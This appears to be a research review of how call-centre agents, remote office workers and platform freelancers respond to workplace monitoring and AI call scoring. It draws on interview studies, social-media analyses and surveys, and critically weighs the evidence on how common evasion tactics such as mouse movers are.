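Open resistance was milder. Agents questioned how the company counted contacts and awarded bonuses, and one refused to have their name on a public whiteboard that showed everyone's statistics. Short-term contracts were the main thing that held agents back. One agent expected that a group complaint would change nothing and that management would not renew the contracts of those who complained. This bears on the evasion condition, because a short contract makes it easy for the employer to punish an open complaint and gives agents a reason to cheat quietly.

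German law gives works councils co-determination over workplace surveillance, which means they can block or shape it. Many of these workplaces had a council, but nearly all the agents thought it had nothing to do with monitoring, so this right was of little use to them.

The Polish interviewees were positive or neutral about monitoring. Operators said that recordings protected them from groundless customer complaints, and one said monitoring gave "a sense of equality". The company picked the interviewees and is unlikely to have chosen its angriest staff, and these operators admitted that their team had more freedom than others in the building. Their reasons are still sensible, and some agents elsewhere probably share them. Breaks were the main source of tension. Operators tried to extend them, but also disciplined one another for running over, because one person's long break kept somebody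 else at her desk.

### The case for looking past the software

*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on 34 interviews from 2022 and early 2023, several years before publication. In the UK, the researchers interviewed 22 people at the telecoms company BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance. The other 12 interviewees worked for Teleperformance in Greece, and all but one were migrants. Some of the Greek interviewees had moderated social media or transcribed audio instead of, or as well as, taking calls.

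Almost no one spoke well of the monitoring. Nick, a BT agent (all the names are pseudonyms), lost adherence points if he started his ten o'clock break at 10:01, even when a customer had kept him on the line. Shane, also at BT, said agents started with ten or eleven targets and ended up with as many as sixteen. Rhys knew nearly all the company's processes by heart but still had to follow scripts, which lengthened his calls while managers pressed him to shorten them. Grace had seen an older colleague "managed out" because he listened to the customer first and did the computer work afterwards. In Athens, Luca felt his job was to satisfy the system rather than the caller.

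When asked to explain these troubles, however, the workers mostly talked about people and business decisions. They said that managers would "chop and change" which figures they checked, and that a bored manager might suddenly take up a new statistic. A supervisor said that directors picked a different problem every month and general managers passed it down, which put pressure on floor staff. Sian said a contact in human resources had admitted that when managers "have got it in for somebody", they find something on the system to use against that person. Agents with a lenient supervisor had the same timers but could largely ignore them.

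Dencik and colleagues conclude that workers "see through" the technology. They want researchers and lawmakers to ask less about what a system does and more about who uses it, how, and under what business model. Managers decide whether to mention a two-minute overrun that a timer records. Employers decide whether to put people on short contracts, take away their paid breaks or tie their bonus to a league table. On this view, European rules such as the GDPR don't address much of how monitoring harms workers, because they deal mainly with data collection and system design.

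Agents at one company had very different experiences with the same systems, which supports the argument. The German interviews also support it. One agent said that metrics were supposed to determine bonuses but that managers actually decided them, and another saw people who smoked with the bosses overrun their breaks without getting into trouble.

But a manager who wants a pretext to get rid of someone can find one on the system only if the system has recorded it, and nobody could hold 10:02 against Nick without a log of every minute. When software automatically totals small overruns, lenient supervisors can also lose the discretion they rely on. People still did much of the judging in 2022, when one Greek worker's bonus depended on two evaluations a week as well as her statistics. The sample may also skew the findings, because many of the BT interviewees belonged to a union, and union members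 are used to seeing a bad system as a dispute with management. The software seems to let a hostile manager do more, while contracts and targets determine how much this harms the worker.

If that is right, a decent supervisor may help an agent more than a trick for fooling the tracker. But this help is a concession that can end when the supervisor leaves or the directors change their priorities.

The interviewees took only modest steps in response to being scored. Many had decided not to care. Nick said that everyone learns "how to play the game", and that people who have been there longer worry less. At BT, most of Amy's colleagues turned their computer cameras away. In Greece, Paul described people putting heavy objects on the keyboard, or moving the mouse every five or six minutes while doing something else. These tricks hide time away from the desk but don't change call ratings.

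Few workers seem to have thought of getting rid of the scoring. Paul said nobody even imagined working without constant measurement. He and his colleagues knew each other mainly through apps such as Microsoft Teams, and he couldn't tell what the others disliked about the job. Unlike Mulholland's smokers, who could compare grievances every day, he had nowhere to do so.

### How common the tactics are

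None of these studies can show how common such tricks are. Even a random sample of 34 workers would give only a rough estimate. If 8% of all agents put weights on their keyboards, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the 34 did. These samples also weren't random. Researchers who recruit through unions reach union members, those who use snowball sampling reach friends of friends, and a company that chooses the interviewees can leave out its critics. Workers also have good reason not to admit to something that could get them fired, while several of them may tell the researcher about the same colleague's outrageous trick because it makes a good story.

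The people who hated the job most may be missing from these studies. A large share of the UK interviewees in Dencik and colleagues' study had been with their employer for more than 15 years, but at the Irish call centre's rate of turnover, practically nobody would last that long. Long-serving agents have found a way to live with monitoring, so their accounts may make calm indifference look more common than it is.

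An undercover researcher can see what workers do without relying on them to admit it. Woodcock, who worked undercover, reports that everyone took part in the misbehaviour to some degree, which is the closest any of these studies comes to giving a frequency. But outsiders can't check his account, which covers one sales floor and counts even asking an extra question in a meeting as taking part. He also joined in, because refusing would have marked him as someone who might expose the others, so he was partly observing his own influence.

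What such studies can establish is that a tactic exists, how it works and what happened to someone who used it.

### When software scores every call

Most of these tactics date from a time when human reviewers listened to only a small share of calls, typically less than 5%, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026). In South Korea, a team leader would pick two or three recordings at random. In March 2026, The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like* reported that some companies there now use AI to review calls, and use the results to rank agents and set their pay.

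British call centres are also moving towards AI scoring of calls. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of telecoms and finance call centres in which 81.3% of respondents faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. At Co-op Legal Services, which advises on wills and probate, an OpenAI model assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026). The company calls the system a support tool that makes no decisions. One worker said it was quite different from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes".

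Suppose an agent takes 2,000 calls a month and deliberately rushes 20 of them. If her team leader listens to three calls at random, he has about a 3% chance of hearing a rushed one. If he could listen to 5% of her calls, the chance would be about 64%. Software that scores all 2,000 calls, with only a 50% chance of detecting each rushed one, would flag about ten of them. The chance that it would miss all 20 is around one in a million.

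The employer still can't be sure from the flags alone which agents are rushing. If the software also wrongly flags 1% of good calls, an honest colleague with the same workload gets 20 flags a month, compared with roughly 30 for the agent who rushes. Managers have to listen to the calls or compare the totals over several months to tell the two apart, and those who don't will punish some honest agents.

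None of the studies followed a call centre as it changed from human listening to automated scoring. The right-hand column below is therefore based mainly on what the software can detect, rather than on observations of agents trying to resist it.

| Tactic | When people listened to a few calls | When software scores every call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging an answering machine as a sale (Mulholland) | Earned bonuses until someone checked | Likely to fail, because the transcript contains no customer |
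| Hanging up on callers (Woodcock; Bronowicka and colleagues) | Lasted four months in one case and led to dismissal in another | Likely to fail, though simple call-length records already exposed it |
| Skipping the script | Safe on most calls | Easy to detect |
| Using approved phrases without meaning them | A human listener might notice | May work better than before |
| Stretching meetings and smoking breaks (Woodcock) | Worked when several people took part | Survives, because there is no call to score, but other timers still run |
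| Turning the camera away (Dencik and colleagues) | Common among one BT agent's colleagues | Survives call scoring, but image recognition could catch it |
| Quitting | Always available | Always available |

Saying the right words is the tactic best suited to the new systems. An agent can pass keyword spotting by reciting the greeting in a bored voice; NICE's *Monitor Agent Phrases* gives "thank you for calling" as a sample phrase. The insurance agent who met an empathy target by repeatedly saying "sorry" used the same weakness. Korean agents say their systems count "cushion words" such as "I see", check the mix of polite and formal verb endings, and measure whether the voice is near a particular musical note. Agents can do all of this without helping the customer. Language models that assess a whole conversation are probably harder to fool than systems that check for listed phrases.

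But agents can perform for the software only if they know what it rewards. Workers told Pannini and Benassi that their scores fell without explanation and that they couldn't see the criteria. Some feared losing points for their accent. This fear is plausible, since *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* gives an example of bias that agents couldn't avoid by handling calls differently. A language model reached opposite judgments on identical conversations after the researchers changed only the agent's name from a woman's to a man's.

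Korean workers have had little say over AI of any kind. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports on a survey of 168 call-centre workers that the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions ran between September and November 2025. Of those who answered, 60.8% said AI had made their conditions worse, and only 1.5%, or two or three people, reported any consultation between management and labour before it was introduced. Average customer complaints rose from 8.55 to 10.08 a day after AI was introduced, although the survey ran only once, so the earlier figure presumably depends on memory. The respondents came from centres with and without AI, and a union survey may have attracted people with grievances. The findings mostly concern automated customer service, not scoring, and Lee reports nothing on how workers resisted.

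Korean agents have had more success defending their jobs. After a bank decided to leave customer service to AI, two of its subcontractors announced 240 layoffs in late 2023. Protests by labour groups and politicians forced the bank to back down. The Korea Times reports no similar success against the scoring.

Agents can still dispute a score, and automated scoring may make disputes more worthwhile. One Korean system deducted points after mistaking the number 18, which sounds like a swear word in Korean, for profanity. Anyone who played the recording would quickly hear the mistake. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge scores and managers could correct errors. But someone needs the time to listen to the call and the authority to change the score, and employers often buy automated scoring so that staff spend less time reviewing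 calls.

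## Interviews and forum posts from remote workers

Remote workers mostly deal with tracking alone, and a researcher can't take a job beside them and watch, as Woodcock did on his sales floor. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what they write online and what they will admit in interviews.

Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) used both forum posts and interviews in *It's Always a Losing Game*. They began with a filtered set of 9,362 posts from 2019 to 2022 on Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under made-up names. Only 783 were relevant, and they labelled 200 of those by theme. They also interviewed ten workers, not all of them remote, between November 2023 and January 2024. Workers responded to tracking by sharing experiences, researching the software, obscuring activity or disabling the tracker, soldiering, taking legal or collective action, and quitting.

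Reddit posts are a poor way to measure how common something is. People are most likely to post about tracking when they have just found a strange program on their laptop or had a warning from a manager, and those who don't mind tracking have little reason to write. Nobody can check whether posters have the jobs they describe or took the advice they got. Interviewers can at least ask follow-up questions, but ten people willing to discuss surveillance with a university researcher are also unlikely to be typical. The posts end in 2022, so we can learn little from them about the newest AI scoring.

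### Comparing notes

Many workers on Reddit described what was happening to them and sympathised with one another. This doesn't stop the tracking, but it can help workers learn whether their employer's demands are unusual. The smokers Mulholland studied all worked for the same company and could in principle have acted together. Reddit users mostly have different employers, so even a long thread of angry replies may not include two people who could petition the same one.

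Ye and Zhao (2024), in *Knowledge Workers of the Digital World, Unite!*, studied "Tui Na Bear", an account with millions of followers on the Chinese social network Weibo. In 2022 it published 306 posts about work, which drew 35,566 comments from about 21,000 people. They coded the posts and the 2,899 comments with more than 20 likes. They treat this material as a "hidden transcript", the political scientist James Scott's term for what subordinates say and do out of their superiors' sight. Commenters swapped advice on getting round office systems, negotiating with the company and passing work to someone else.

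Work pressure came up in 19.3% of the posts and comments, more than any other theme. Tracking had no category of its own, so the figures don't show how much of the anger it caused. The cut-off of 20 likes also favours funny or bitter comments, so workers who had come to terms with tracking are probably underrepresented.

Ye and Zhao also interviewed 13 office workers in December 2022 and January 2023, whose feelings were more mixed. Much of the tracking they faced came through ordinary office software. Read receipts, which they couldn't switch off, let both colleagues and managers see who had opened a message without answering it. Shared documents recorded who had written what. Three people in sales faced something closer to a call-centre system, which counted their calls, the potential clients they had added as contacts, and their sales. Their superiors used the results to set their pay.

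Nine of the 13 interviewees saw their work as a job done for money, two as a career and two as a calling. Those who saw it as a job or career complained that the time-keeping machines recorded overtime and so turned it into a contest to be the last to leave. The two with a calling played down the surveillance. Ye and Zhao suggest that a person's attitude to work and the complexity of the work can both make surveillance easier to accept, but two people are too few to separate these causes. The paper lists tracking tools for seven interviewees, and neither of these two is among them, so they may have minded tracking less because they were tracked less.

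In *More Than Monitoring*, the introduction to the set of articles that includes this study, Munn (2024) calls the workers' responses ambivalent because they neither fully condemn surveillance nor endorse it. That seems a fair description of the interviews, but the Weibo comments were overwhelmingly negative.

Workers also tried to find out what the software did. This is hard because a vendor's documentation doesn't show which features an employer has switched on. Munn adds that employers increasingly run monitoring through cloud services, so there may be no program to find on a worker's computer. If workers search for answers on a tracked computer, a screenshot may capture the search.

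One data worker interviewed by Sum and colleagues had to maintain a score of 85% that nobody had explained. The contracts officer's score for the same hour changed with the tracker's settings. A worker who doesn't know the settings can't tell whether she is failing because she spends too long reading or because she pauses between sentences, and she can't show her manager that the number is wrong.

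### Cameras, trackers and faked activity

Another interviewee, a customer support agent, worked for an employer whose voice analysis software had flagged her as angry when she wasn't. She sometimes kept her camera off, although she had seen colleagues lose their jobs for refusing. She may have been protected by the ambiguity, since a camera that is off now and then could just mean a bad connection, while a manager is sure to notice an outright refusal. Keeping the camera off gave her some privacy at home but didn't affect the voice analysis, which an agent can't avoid in the same way because she has to talk to do her job.

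A third worker used her own computer and still could not disable the tracker. An employer can make the tracker a condition of the job or of getting paid, even on a computer the worker owns. Using a personal computer may leave a worker worse off, because the tracker takes screenshots on the same device that holds her bank statements, medical letters and job applications. An employee with a company laptop can shut it at the end of the day and keep her private life on another machine.

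Two of the ten said nobody had ever caught their evasion, though one of them isn't listed as a remote worker. This is weak evidence that evasion is safe. Even if employers eventually caught half of all evaders, there would be a one-in-four chance that two picked at random had both escaped. These two also weren't picked at random, and people who have lost a job over faked activity may be less willing to talk about it. Tribunal records have the opposite bias, because they contain only people who were caught. The two accounts do show that some employers who track their staff miss evasion, or notice it and don't act.

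Chinese workers described more elaborate methods. One Weibo commenter used an app that faked their location to get past a clocking-in system, so they could arrive late or leave early. Another stayed in bed while a prerecorded avatar attended online meetings. A third reported that a senior colleague, whom they called the best slacker in the office, had written a program that clicked the mouse at random whenever she was away. Ye and Zhao call this technical resistance and say that workers form "a cohesive front". The comments don't support that description, because each person was gaining time for themselves. The account of the senior colleague's program is also second-hand, and the commenter didn't say how long it worked.

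Ye and Zhao also describe a cycle much like the one Anteby and Chan found among airport screeners. People at home have ready excuses for answering late, tasks take longer, and managers respond with more surveillance. This is plausible, but the study didn't follow any manager over time. Its closest evidence is an interviewee who managed others and had them report on the day's work every evening, in a meeting or in the group chat.

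### Working slowly

Working slowly on purpose is probably safer for an office worker than for a call-centre agent, because a spreadsheet has no standard handle time and the manager may not know how long it should take. "Never finish an Excel sheet too quickly", one Weibo commenter advised, and suggested taking a whole day over it. Another had dozens of projects, all of which the manager had marked urgent, and planned to take their time and let the managers worry.

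Ye and Zhao treat feigned ignorance as a separate strategy, in which the worker pretends to be a little slow-witted so that the team expects less of her. She has to do well enough to keep her job but not so well that she is promoted, which would bring more work. Loafing and feigned ignorance both depend on the employer not knowing what the worker could do if she tried. A newcomer can hide this more easily than someone who has already worked fast for two years.

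An activity score does little to stop soldiering (deliberately working slowly) and may even reward it. A worker who finishes a spreadsheet in two hours and then spends an hour thinking looks idle for that hour, but she would look busy if she tapped steadily at the same spreadsheet all day. The employer would have to judge the spreadsheet itself to see the difference.

### Lawyers and unions

Sum and colleagues also found legal and collective action among workers' responses. For someone working at home, both are much harder than complaining online, because she needs to know what the law allows where she lives or find colleagues who will act with her. Legal action is difficult in sub-Saharan Africa because, according to Dinika's *Trapped in the Matrix*, regulation there is markedly underdeveloped, without enforceable labour standards for people who find work through online platforms.

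On Weibo, labour law and social security came up in only 2.7% of the posts and comments that Ye and Zhao coded, but these had the most positive tone of any theme. Many were about workers who had taken a company to court and won. The cases were about companies that had defaulted on their obligations, not about tracking, but the posts suggest that people who mostly complain can be cheered by news of someone like them winning.

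Ye and Zhao are inconsistent about what these comments might lead to. They first write that hidden resistance could easily become a practical force and prepare the way for a new class consciousness. A page later they conclude that these workers are unlikely to act collectively and that the comments mainly give them an emotional outlet. They point out that Chinese authorities censor labour activity online and can punish people for what they post, and that unclear court rulings discourage workers from asserting their rights openly. The commenters also mostly want employers to obey the existing limits on working hours, and Ye and Zhao think them less likely to take radical action than China's migrant workers, who have done so before. Their evidence better supports the second conclusion, since they found plenty of shared anger but no case of commenters organising.

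### Quitting

Reddit posters most often advised quitting, but that doesn't mean most workers quit. The strangers giving this advice didn't have to give up their own jobs, and the original poster may have had rent to pay. One Weibo commenter lacked the courage to resign and hoped to get fired instead.

Quitting leaves a worker better off only if she then stays free of tracking for long enough. The earlier example put the cost of losing a job at £1,500 for a specialist and £5,000 for an ordinary worker. If quitting costs the same, and being free of tracking is worth £150 a month to each of them, the specialist needs ten months without tracking to come out ahead and the ordinary worker needs almost three years. (Either would lose less by finding the new job first.) The advice to quit therefore works best for people with scarce skills, who could also have bargained with their employer. It is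 least useful in occupations where most employers track, because the next employer may install a tracker within a year.

Woodcock suggested that quitting is more like striking than it looks. This seems less true of remote workers, who leave one at a time and may never learn that a colleague left for the same reason. If five people quit in a year because of an activity score, their employer may not learn why either, unless they say so when they leave.

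### Freelancers on a platform

Upwork lets freelancers decline its tracker, but it guarantees their pay if a client refuses to pay only when they accept it. This gives them a reason to accept tracking, though they ought to find it easier to refuse because they choose their clients. BuzzFeed News' *Upwork Freelancers Who Want Guaranteed Pay Have To Opt In To Invasive Tracking Software* described this arrangement in 2018, when Upwork said 85% of the projects on its site didn't require time tracking.

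A freelancer who refuses tracking gives up the payment guarantee, and how much that costs her depends on the client. On a hypothetical $1,200 job, the guarantee is worth $120 if a new client has a 10% chance of refusing to pay. With a client she has worked for over several years, the chance might be 1% and the guarantee worth $12. A beginner, who knows none of her clients, therefore pays ten times as much for the same privacy as an established freelancer working for a long-term client. Mary Gray of Microsoft Research made a related point to BuzzFeed News, that the people least able to refuse tracked jobs are the ones likely to give up their right to work unwatched.

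Some freelancers wanted the tracker. Jack Larsen, who had billed more than 1,000 hours through Upwork, found it "super invasive at first" but came to rely on it. A client had once disputed his hours, and he won because the screenshots showed him working on the project. The Polish call-centre operators valued their recordings for much the same reason. The sociologist Karen Gregory read Upwork's forums and found that some people were deeply offended by the screenshots, while others were convinced that the screenshots built a good reputation.

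Once the tracker is running, smaller refusals also cost money. A freelancer can delete a screenshot that shows something private, but she loses the ten minutes of tracked time that go with it, worth $5 at $30 an hour. She can claim the time manually, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. One freelancer told BuzzFeed News that he put off going to the toilet for three or four minutes when he thought a screenshot was due.

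Cameron and Rahman's main finding in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* is that freelancers have the most room to resist before a job starts and less at each later stage. They studied a large freelance platform that they call FindWork. One of them interviewed 59 freelancers between 2016 and 2018, and the platform supplied the messages from 200 projects. The study is about client ratings, which decide who gets the next job, not activity tracking. The right-hand column below is an attempt to apply the same idea to tracking, using BuzzFeed News's reporting.

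| Stage | Resisting ratings (Cameron and Rahman) | Likely equivalent for tracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the job | Asking the client to promise five stars, or bidding low in return for them | Choosing jobs that don't require the tracker |
| During the job | Splitting the project into several contracts, holding back work, or cancelling | Deleting a screenshot and losing the tracked time |
| After the job | Filing a dispute that the freelancer expects to lose | Contesting the client's account of the hours |

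Freelancers could lose money at the middle stage. One programmer spent more than 20 hours on an app without getting it to work, and offered to refund two of those hours. When the client threatened a bad rating, he raised the offer to eight. The client then gave him five stars in exchange for the unfinished code. Another freelancer cancelled a contract after 20 hours of work and took no money, because a client who hasn't paid can't leave a rating.

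These tactics worked because clients cared little about the ratings they gave and the platform didn't seem to read the messages. Tracking is different because a client who pays by the hour cares a good deal about the hours. The platform may also start reading messages, since software can now scan every one.

Freelancers can also keep records of their own. De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers*, interviewed 16 Upwork workers about "sousveillance", in which the people under surveillance monitor those above them. The study counts any collection of data about a client or platform as sousveillance, and all 16 had done it. Most freelancers presumably have too, if only by saving a chat. The workers said it helped them anticipate what clients wanted and often improved trust. They also worried about the time it took, privacy and breaking the platform's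 rules.

Such records could help most in a dispute over hours. BuzzFeed News reported that Upwork kept the detailed activity data for up to a year and let clients, but not freelancers, download it. A freelancer with her own dated screenshots can compare them with the client's figures. But the screenshots can only help her win a dispute about the tracking data, and her next job will use the same tracker.

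### Isolation and short contracts

*Hidden transcripts of the gig economy* (Anwar and Graham, 2020) draws on 65 interviews with remote platform workers in five African countries. Unions were almost absent, and the workers were too scattered to gain much strength from organising, so they mostly acted alone and out of their clients' sight. Some kept in touch through closed Facebook groups and WhatsApp, where people who had never met could talk without clients seeing.

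Isolation also makes refusal less effective, because when one freelancer refuses a tracker, the client can hire the next bidder. African freelancers bid against low-priced rivals in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of another study by Anwar and Graham. A boycott of tracked jobs would therefore have to include competing freelancers on two continents.

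De Los Santos and colleagues report that clients also often press freelancers into contracts that forbid tools for blocking surveillance. A freelancer who uses one anyway breaks the contract, and the client may treat that as a reason not to pay. Munn notes that casual and temporary workers usually lack the protections of full-time employees. The client may not even need a breach, since clients can end a contract without warning and withhold pay for work they call unsatisfactory, according to the Montreal summary.

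Short contracts discourage workers from complaining mainly when they hope for another contract, as in the German call centres. Freelancers who want repeat work also have to consider their ratings, which one FindWork freelancer called "more important than money". A contractor with two weeks left and a good job waiting elsewhere can complain fairly safely, but by then the client has little reason to change anything for her.

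## Surveys of how common evasion and opposition are

Only a survey can show how many workers use the tactics described in interviews and forum posts. Surveys measure tracking fairly well, but the evidence on evasion is much weaker because official and academic surveys mostly cover whether employers track workers and how workers feel about it. Nearly all the figures on mouse-mover use come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

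### How common tracking is

Estimates of how many workers are tracked depend heavily on what counts as tracking. In July 2024 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,273 US workers for the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports that 68% described some form of electronic monitoring, but this includes security cameras and key cards. Far fewer said their employer regularly tracked their productivity, "such as tracking how fast you work or the quality of your work". In Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), Hertel-Fernandez compares that result with the larger American Job Quality Survey, which Gallup and several partners ran in early 2025.

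In *Workplace Monitoring* (2022), YouGov came closest to asking about an activity score. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, used a random sample of mobile phone numbers, which is better than a panel of people who signed up to answer surveys. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) covers every EU member state, with a sample of over 70,000, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey.

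| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equitable Growth, 2024 | 1,273 US workers | Regular electronic tracking of productivity | 37% |
| American Job Quality Survey, 2025 | Employees among 18,429 US adults in paid work | Technology that monitors performance, at least "a little" | 42% |
| YouGov, 2022 | 1,000 US adults, about half of them in work | Employer "tracks your active and idle working time" | 30% |
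| Mac and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,014 Californians | Employer "keeps track of how quickly I am working" | 38% |
| Joint Research Centre, 2024–25 | EU workers | Automatic monitoring of working hours | 37% |
| Joint Research Centre, 2024–25 | EU workers | Monitoring of internet use | 14% |
| Eurofound, 2024 | European workers | A computer programme monitors performance to a large or some extent | 17% |

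In California, remote workers were less likely than on-site workers to say their employer tracked their speed (32% against 43%). The survey statement doesn't mention software, so it would cover a supervisor with a stopwatch but might not cover a program that logs mouse movement. A smaller US survey that asked about activity tracking found the opposite, with 25% of remote and hybrid staff reporting it against 18% of on-site staff. Both results could be right if remote workers face less supervision overall but more activity tracking.

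Employers report much more tracking than employees do. In ExpressVPN's *U.S. survey* of 1,500 employers and 1,500 employees, 74% of the employers said they monitored work online, but only 22% of the employees knew that their own employer did. The two groups presumably came from different companies, which may explain part of the gap.

A British statistic has the same problem. Employment Law Worldview's *UK government issues consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* describes a rise in the share of organisations tracking workers, from one in five in 2023 to one in three in 2025. The later figure comes from a Chartered Management Institute survey of managers. The earlier one seems to come from the data protection regulator, which had asked members of the public whether they thought an employer was monitoring them, according to K24 Digital's *Survey shows a third of companies using software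 to secretly monitor employees*. Tracking may well have grown, but the change in who answered could alone explain the rise. The managers' answers are also unreliable, since about a third didn't know what tracking their organisation did, according to Briefly's *A third of UK firms using 'bossware' to monitor workers' activity*.

Many workers don't know whether their employer tracks them. The share who were unsure was 17% in the American Job Quality Survey, 22% in YouGov's survey, and 36% in a 2023 survey of 2,300 US professionals by the jobs site Glassdoor (Fortune, 2023). Workers who don't know about a tracker have no reason to evade it, so including them probably lowers the figures for evasion.

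### The mouse mover in one worker out of six

In a survey of 1,016 employed Americans by Software Finder, an online marketplace for business software, one in six admitted using a mouse jiggler (also called a mouse mover). BenefitsPRO's *Are you being watched* (2024) covered the results that November. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* reported the figure to its British readers, and it is often mistaken for a British one.

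ITPro also left out that the 17% who admitted using a mouse mover were 17% of *tracked* employees. About 650 of the 1,016 respondents were employees rather than managers, and one in five of them said their employer tracked their activity. That leaves about 130 people, of whom some 22 admitted using a mouse mover, or roughly one in thirty of the employees surveyed. Sampling error alone could put the true share among tracked employees anywhere from about 10% to 24%. Software Finder's summary rounds the 17% up to "nearly 1 in 5" and doesn't give the wording of the question.

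Cube Technology's *UK Employers Ramp Up Workplace Surveillance* reports a lower figure for Britain, where 11% of employees used mouse movers or keyboard simulators. The number apparently comes from a survey of 1,000 UK employees that ExpressVPN (2025) published that January. Apploye's *What is a Mouse Jiggler?* repeats it, crediting only "a recent survey". Apploye sells tracking software and can cite the figure to employers as evidence that staff cheat. ExpressVPN sells a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts internet traffic, and can cite the same figure to workers as evidence that they need protection.

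### Vague questions and interested sponsors

Other surveys give much higher figures for faking work, mostly because their questions are broader. LendingTree's *Nearly 40% of Remote Employees Have Made It Look Like They Were* asked about "software or hacks". IT Brief UK's *Over a third of UK workers engage in 'pretend productivity'* reports a survey by Workhuman, which sells HR software, and Fortune (2023) reports one by the software company Visier. Malwarebytes' *Working from home?* (2021) gives an older figure.

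| Survey | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube Technology, apparently from ExpressVPN, 2025 | 1,000 UK employees | Mouse movers or keyboard simulators | 11% |
| ExpressVPN, undated | 1,500 US employees | Mouse movers "or similar devices" | 12% |
| Software Finder, 2024 | About 130 tracked US employees | Mouse movers | 17% |
| Malwarebytes, 2021 | Workers who knew their employer watched them | "Anti-surveillance" software | 31% |
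| Workhuman, 2024 | 1,000 UK full-time employees | "Faking activity" | 36% |
| LendingTree, 2025 | Over 450 US remote and hybrid workers | Having ever used "software or hacks" to look busy when not working | 39% |
| Visier, 2023 | 1,000 US workers | Over 10 hours a week of "productivity theater" | 43% |

Between 11% and 17% of respondents say yes when asked about a specific device, and between 31% and 43% do when the question is vaguer. Visier defined productivity theater as work that looks busy without creating value, which could include attending a useless meeting because a manager required it. LendingTree asked about a person's entire time as a remote worker, so someone who used a trick once in 2021 counts the same as someone who uses it daily.

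A sponsor can get a high number without inventing anything by choosing a loose question, combining several answers or putting the most alarming result in the headline. ExpressVPN reports in its headline that nearly one in four US employees fake productivity, but its list of tactics includes scheduling emails and using a virtual background on video calls. The page also advertises the company's VPN as protection for workers, although a VPN can't stop a tracker installed on the same computer from counting mouse movements.

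None of these companies appears to have used a random sample, and the wording of most of their questions is hard to find. The 11% and 12% figures for mouse movers are the most useful because the question is concrete and the samples are reasonably large. They are still rough guesses about the UK and US workforces, and they provide little information about call-centre agents.

### Why an admission is hard to interpret

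Workers who fear losing their jobs have as much reason to hide a mouse mover in a survey as in an interview, even if the survey is described as anonymous. Some may be answering on the tracked computer. In CraftJack's *Nationwide Survey of Remote Work Habits and Trends in 2023*, a survey of 1,000 US workers, most respondents "didn't fess up" to using a mouse mover. That wording implies that any of them might have been lying, but most were probably telling the truth.

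Errors also run the other way. Some people in paid online panels click through without reading, and a few tick "yes" to everything. If π is the true share of workers who evade tracking, h the share of evaders who admit it and f the share of everyone else who tick the box anyway, the survey will report

r = πh + (1 − π)f

Suppose half of evaders admit it in a survey. If nobody ticks the box by mistake, a reported 6% means 12% of workers evade. If 5% of honest workers tick it by mistake, a true share of only 2% also produces a reported figure of about 6%. Such mistakes especially distort estimates of rare behaviour, because honest workers far outnumber evaders. ExpressVPN's US results give some reason for concern. The shares for its five listed tactics add up to 68%, yet only 24% of employees admitted to any, so those employees must have ticked an average of almost three. They may really use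 several tactics, or some of them may have ticked boxes at random.

Researchers can partly correct for the denials with a method called randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't show that any particular person is evading, but researchers can still estimate how many are. If 56% say "yes", about 12% are evading. But with 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about six points either way, compared with two for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. None of the evasion surveys above describes using this method.

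Using a mouse mover also doesn't prove that somebody was idle. Like the contracts officer, they may have been reading, or they may have wanted to stop their screen from locking during a phone call. LendingTree's results suggest that many people who use such tricks still work their expected hours. Of the remote workers it surveyed, 39% had used software or hacks to look busy, but only 18% said they worked fewer hours than their employer expected. Even if all of the 18% had used such tricks, at least 21% of the remote workers, more than half of those who had faked activity, had done so while working at least the expected hours by their own account. Some may have judged themselves too generously, since half of the remote workers estimated that they worked six hours a day or less.

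Surveys can't show whether a tactic worked, either. Workers know whether they used a mouse mover but often can't know whether their manager noticed. In Software Finder's survey, 90% of managers who tracked activity looked at the data at least once a week, but a manager can look at a fake score without realizing it's fake. Workers who were caught and fired may no longer be in tracked jobs, in which case a survey of tracked workers would miss them. To measure success, researchers would need to follow the same workers over time and compare their answers with their employers' records.

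### What workers object to

Workers dislike some kinds of monitoring far more than others. In YouGov's 2022 poll, 47% of US adults opposed employers tracking active and idle time and 35% supported it. Yet 51% of them thought employers should be able to monitor electronic activity on company devices if they told their staff. In a SurveyMonkey survey that gave email and location as examples, 62% of workers considered it appropriate for an employer to monitor them with technology. Webcam monitoring is less popular. In a 2021 poll by the British union Prospect, 52% wanted it banned and another 28% wanted it regulated, according to ITPro's *A third of UK workers are surveilled by employers*.

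The mild reaction to computer monitoring is consistent with European data. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that tracking workers' bodies and movements was associated with clearly worse job quality, while digital activity monitoring had a modestly negative or neutral association. The purpose of monitoring also seems to matter. Hertel-Fernandez found that 57% of workers who strongly agreed that monitoring served to discipline people said they worked faster than was safe or healthy, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed.

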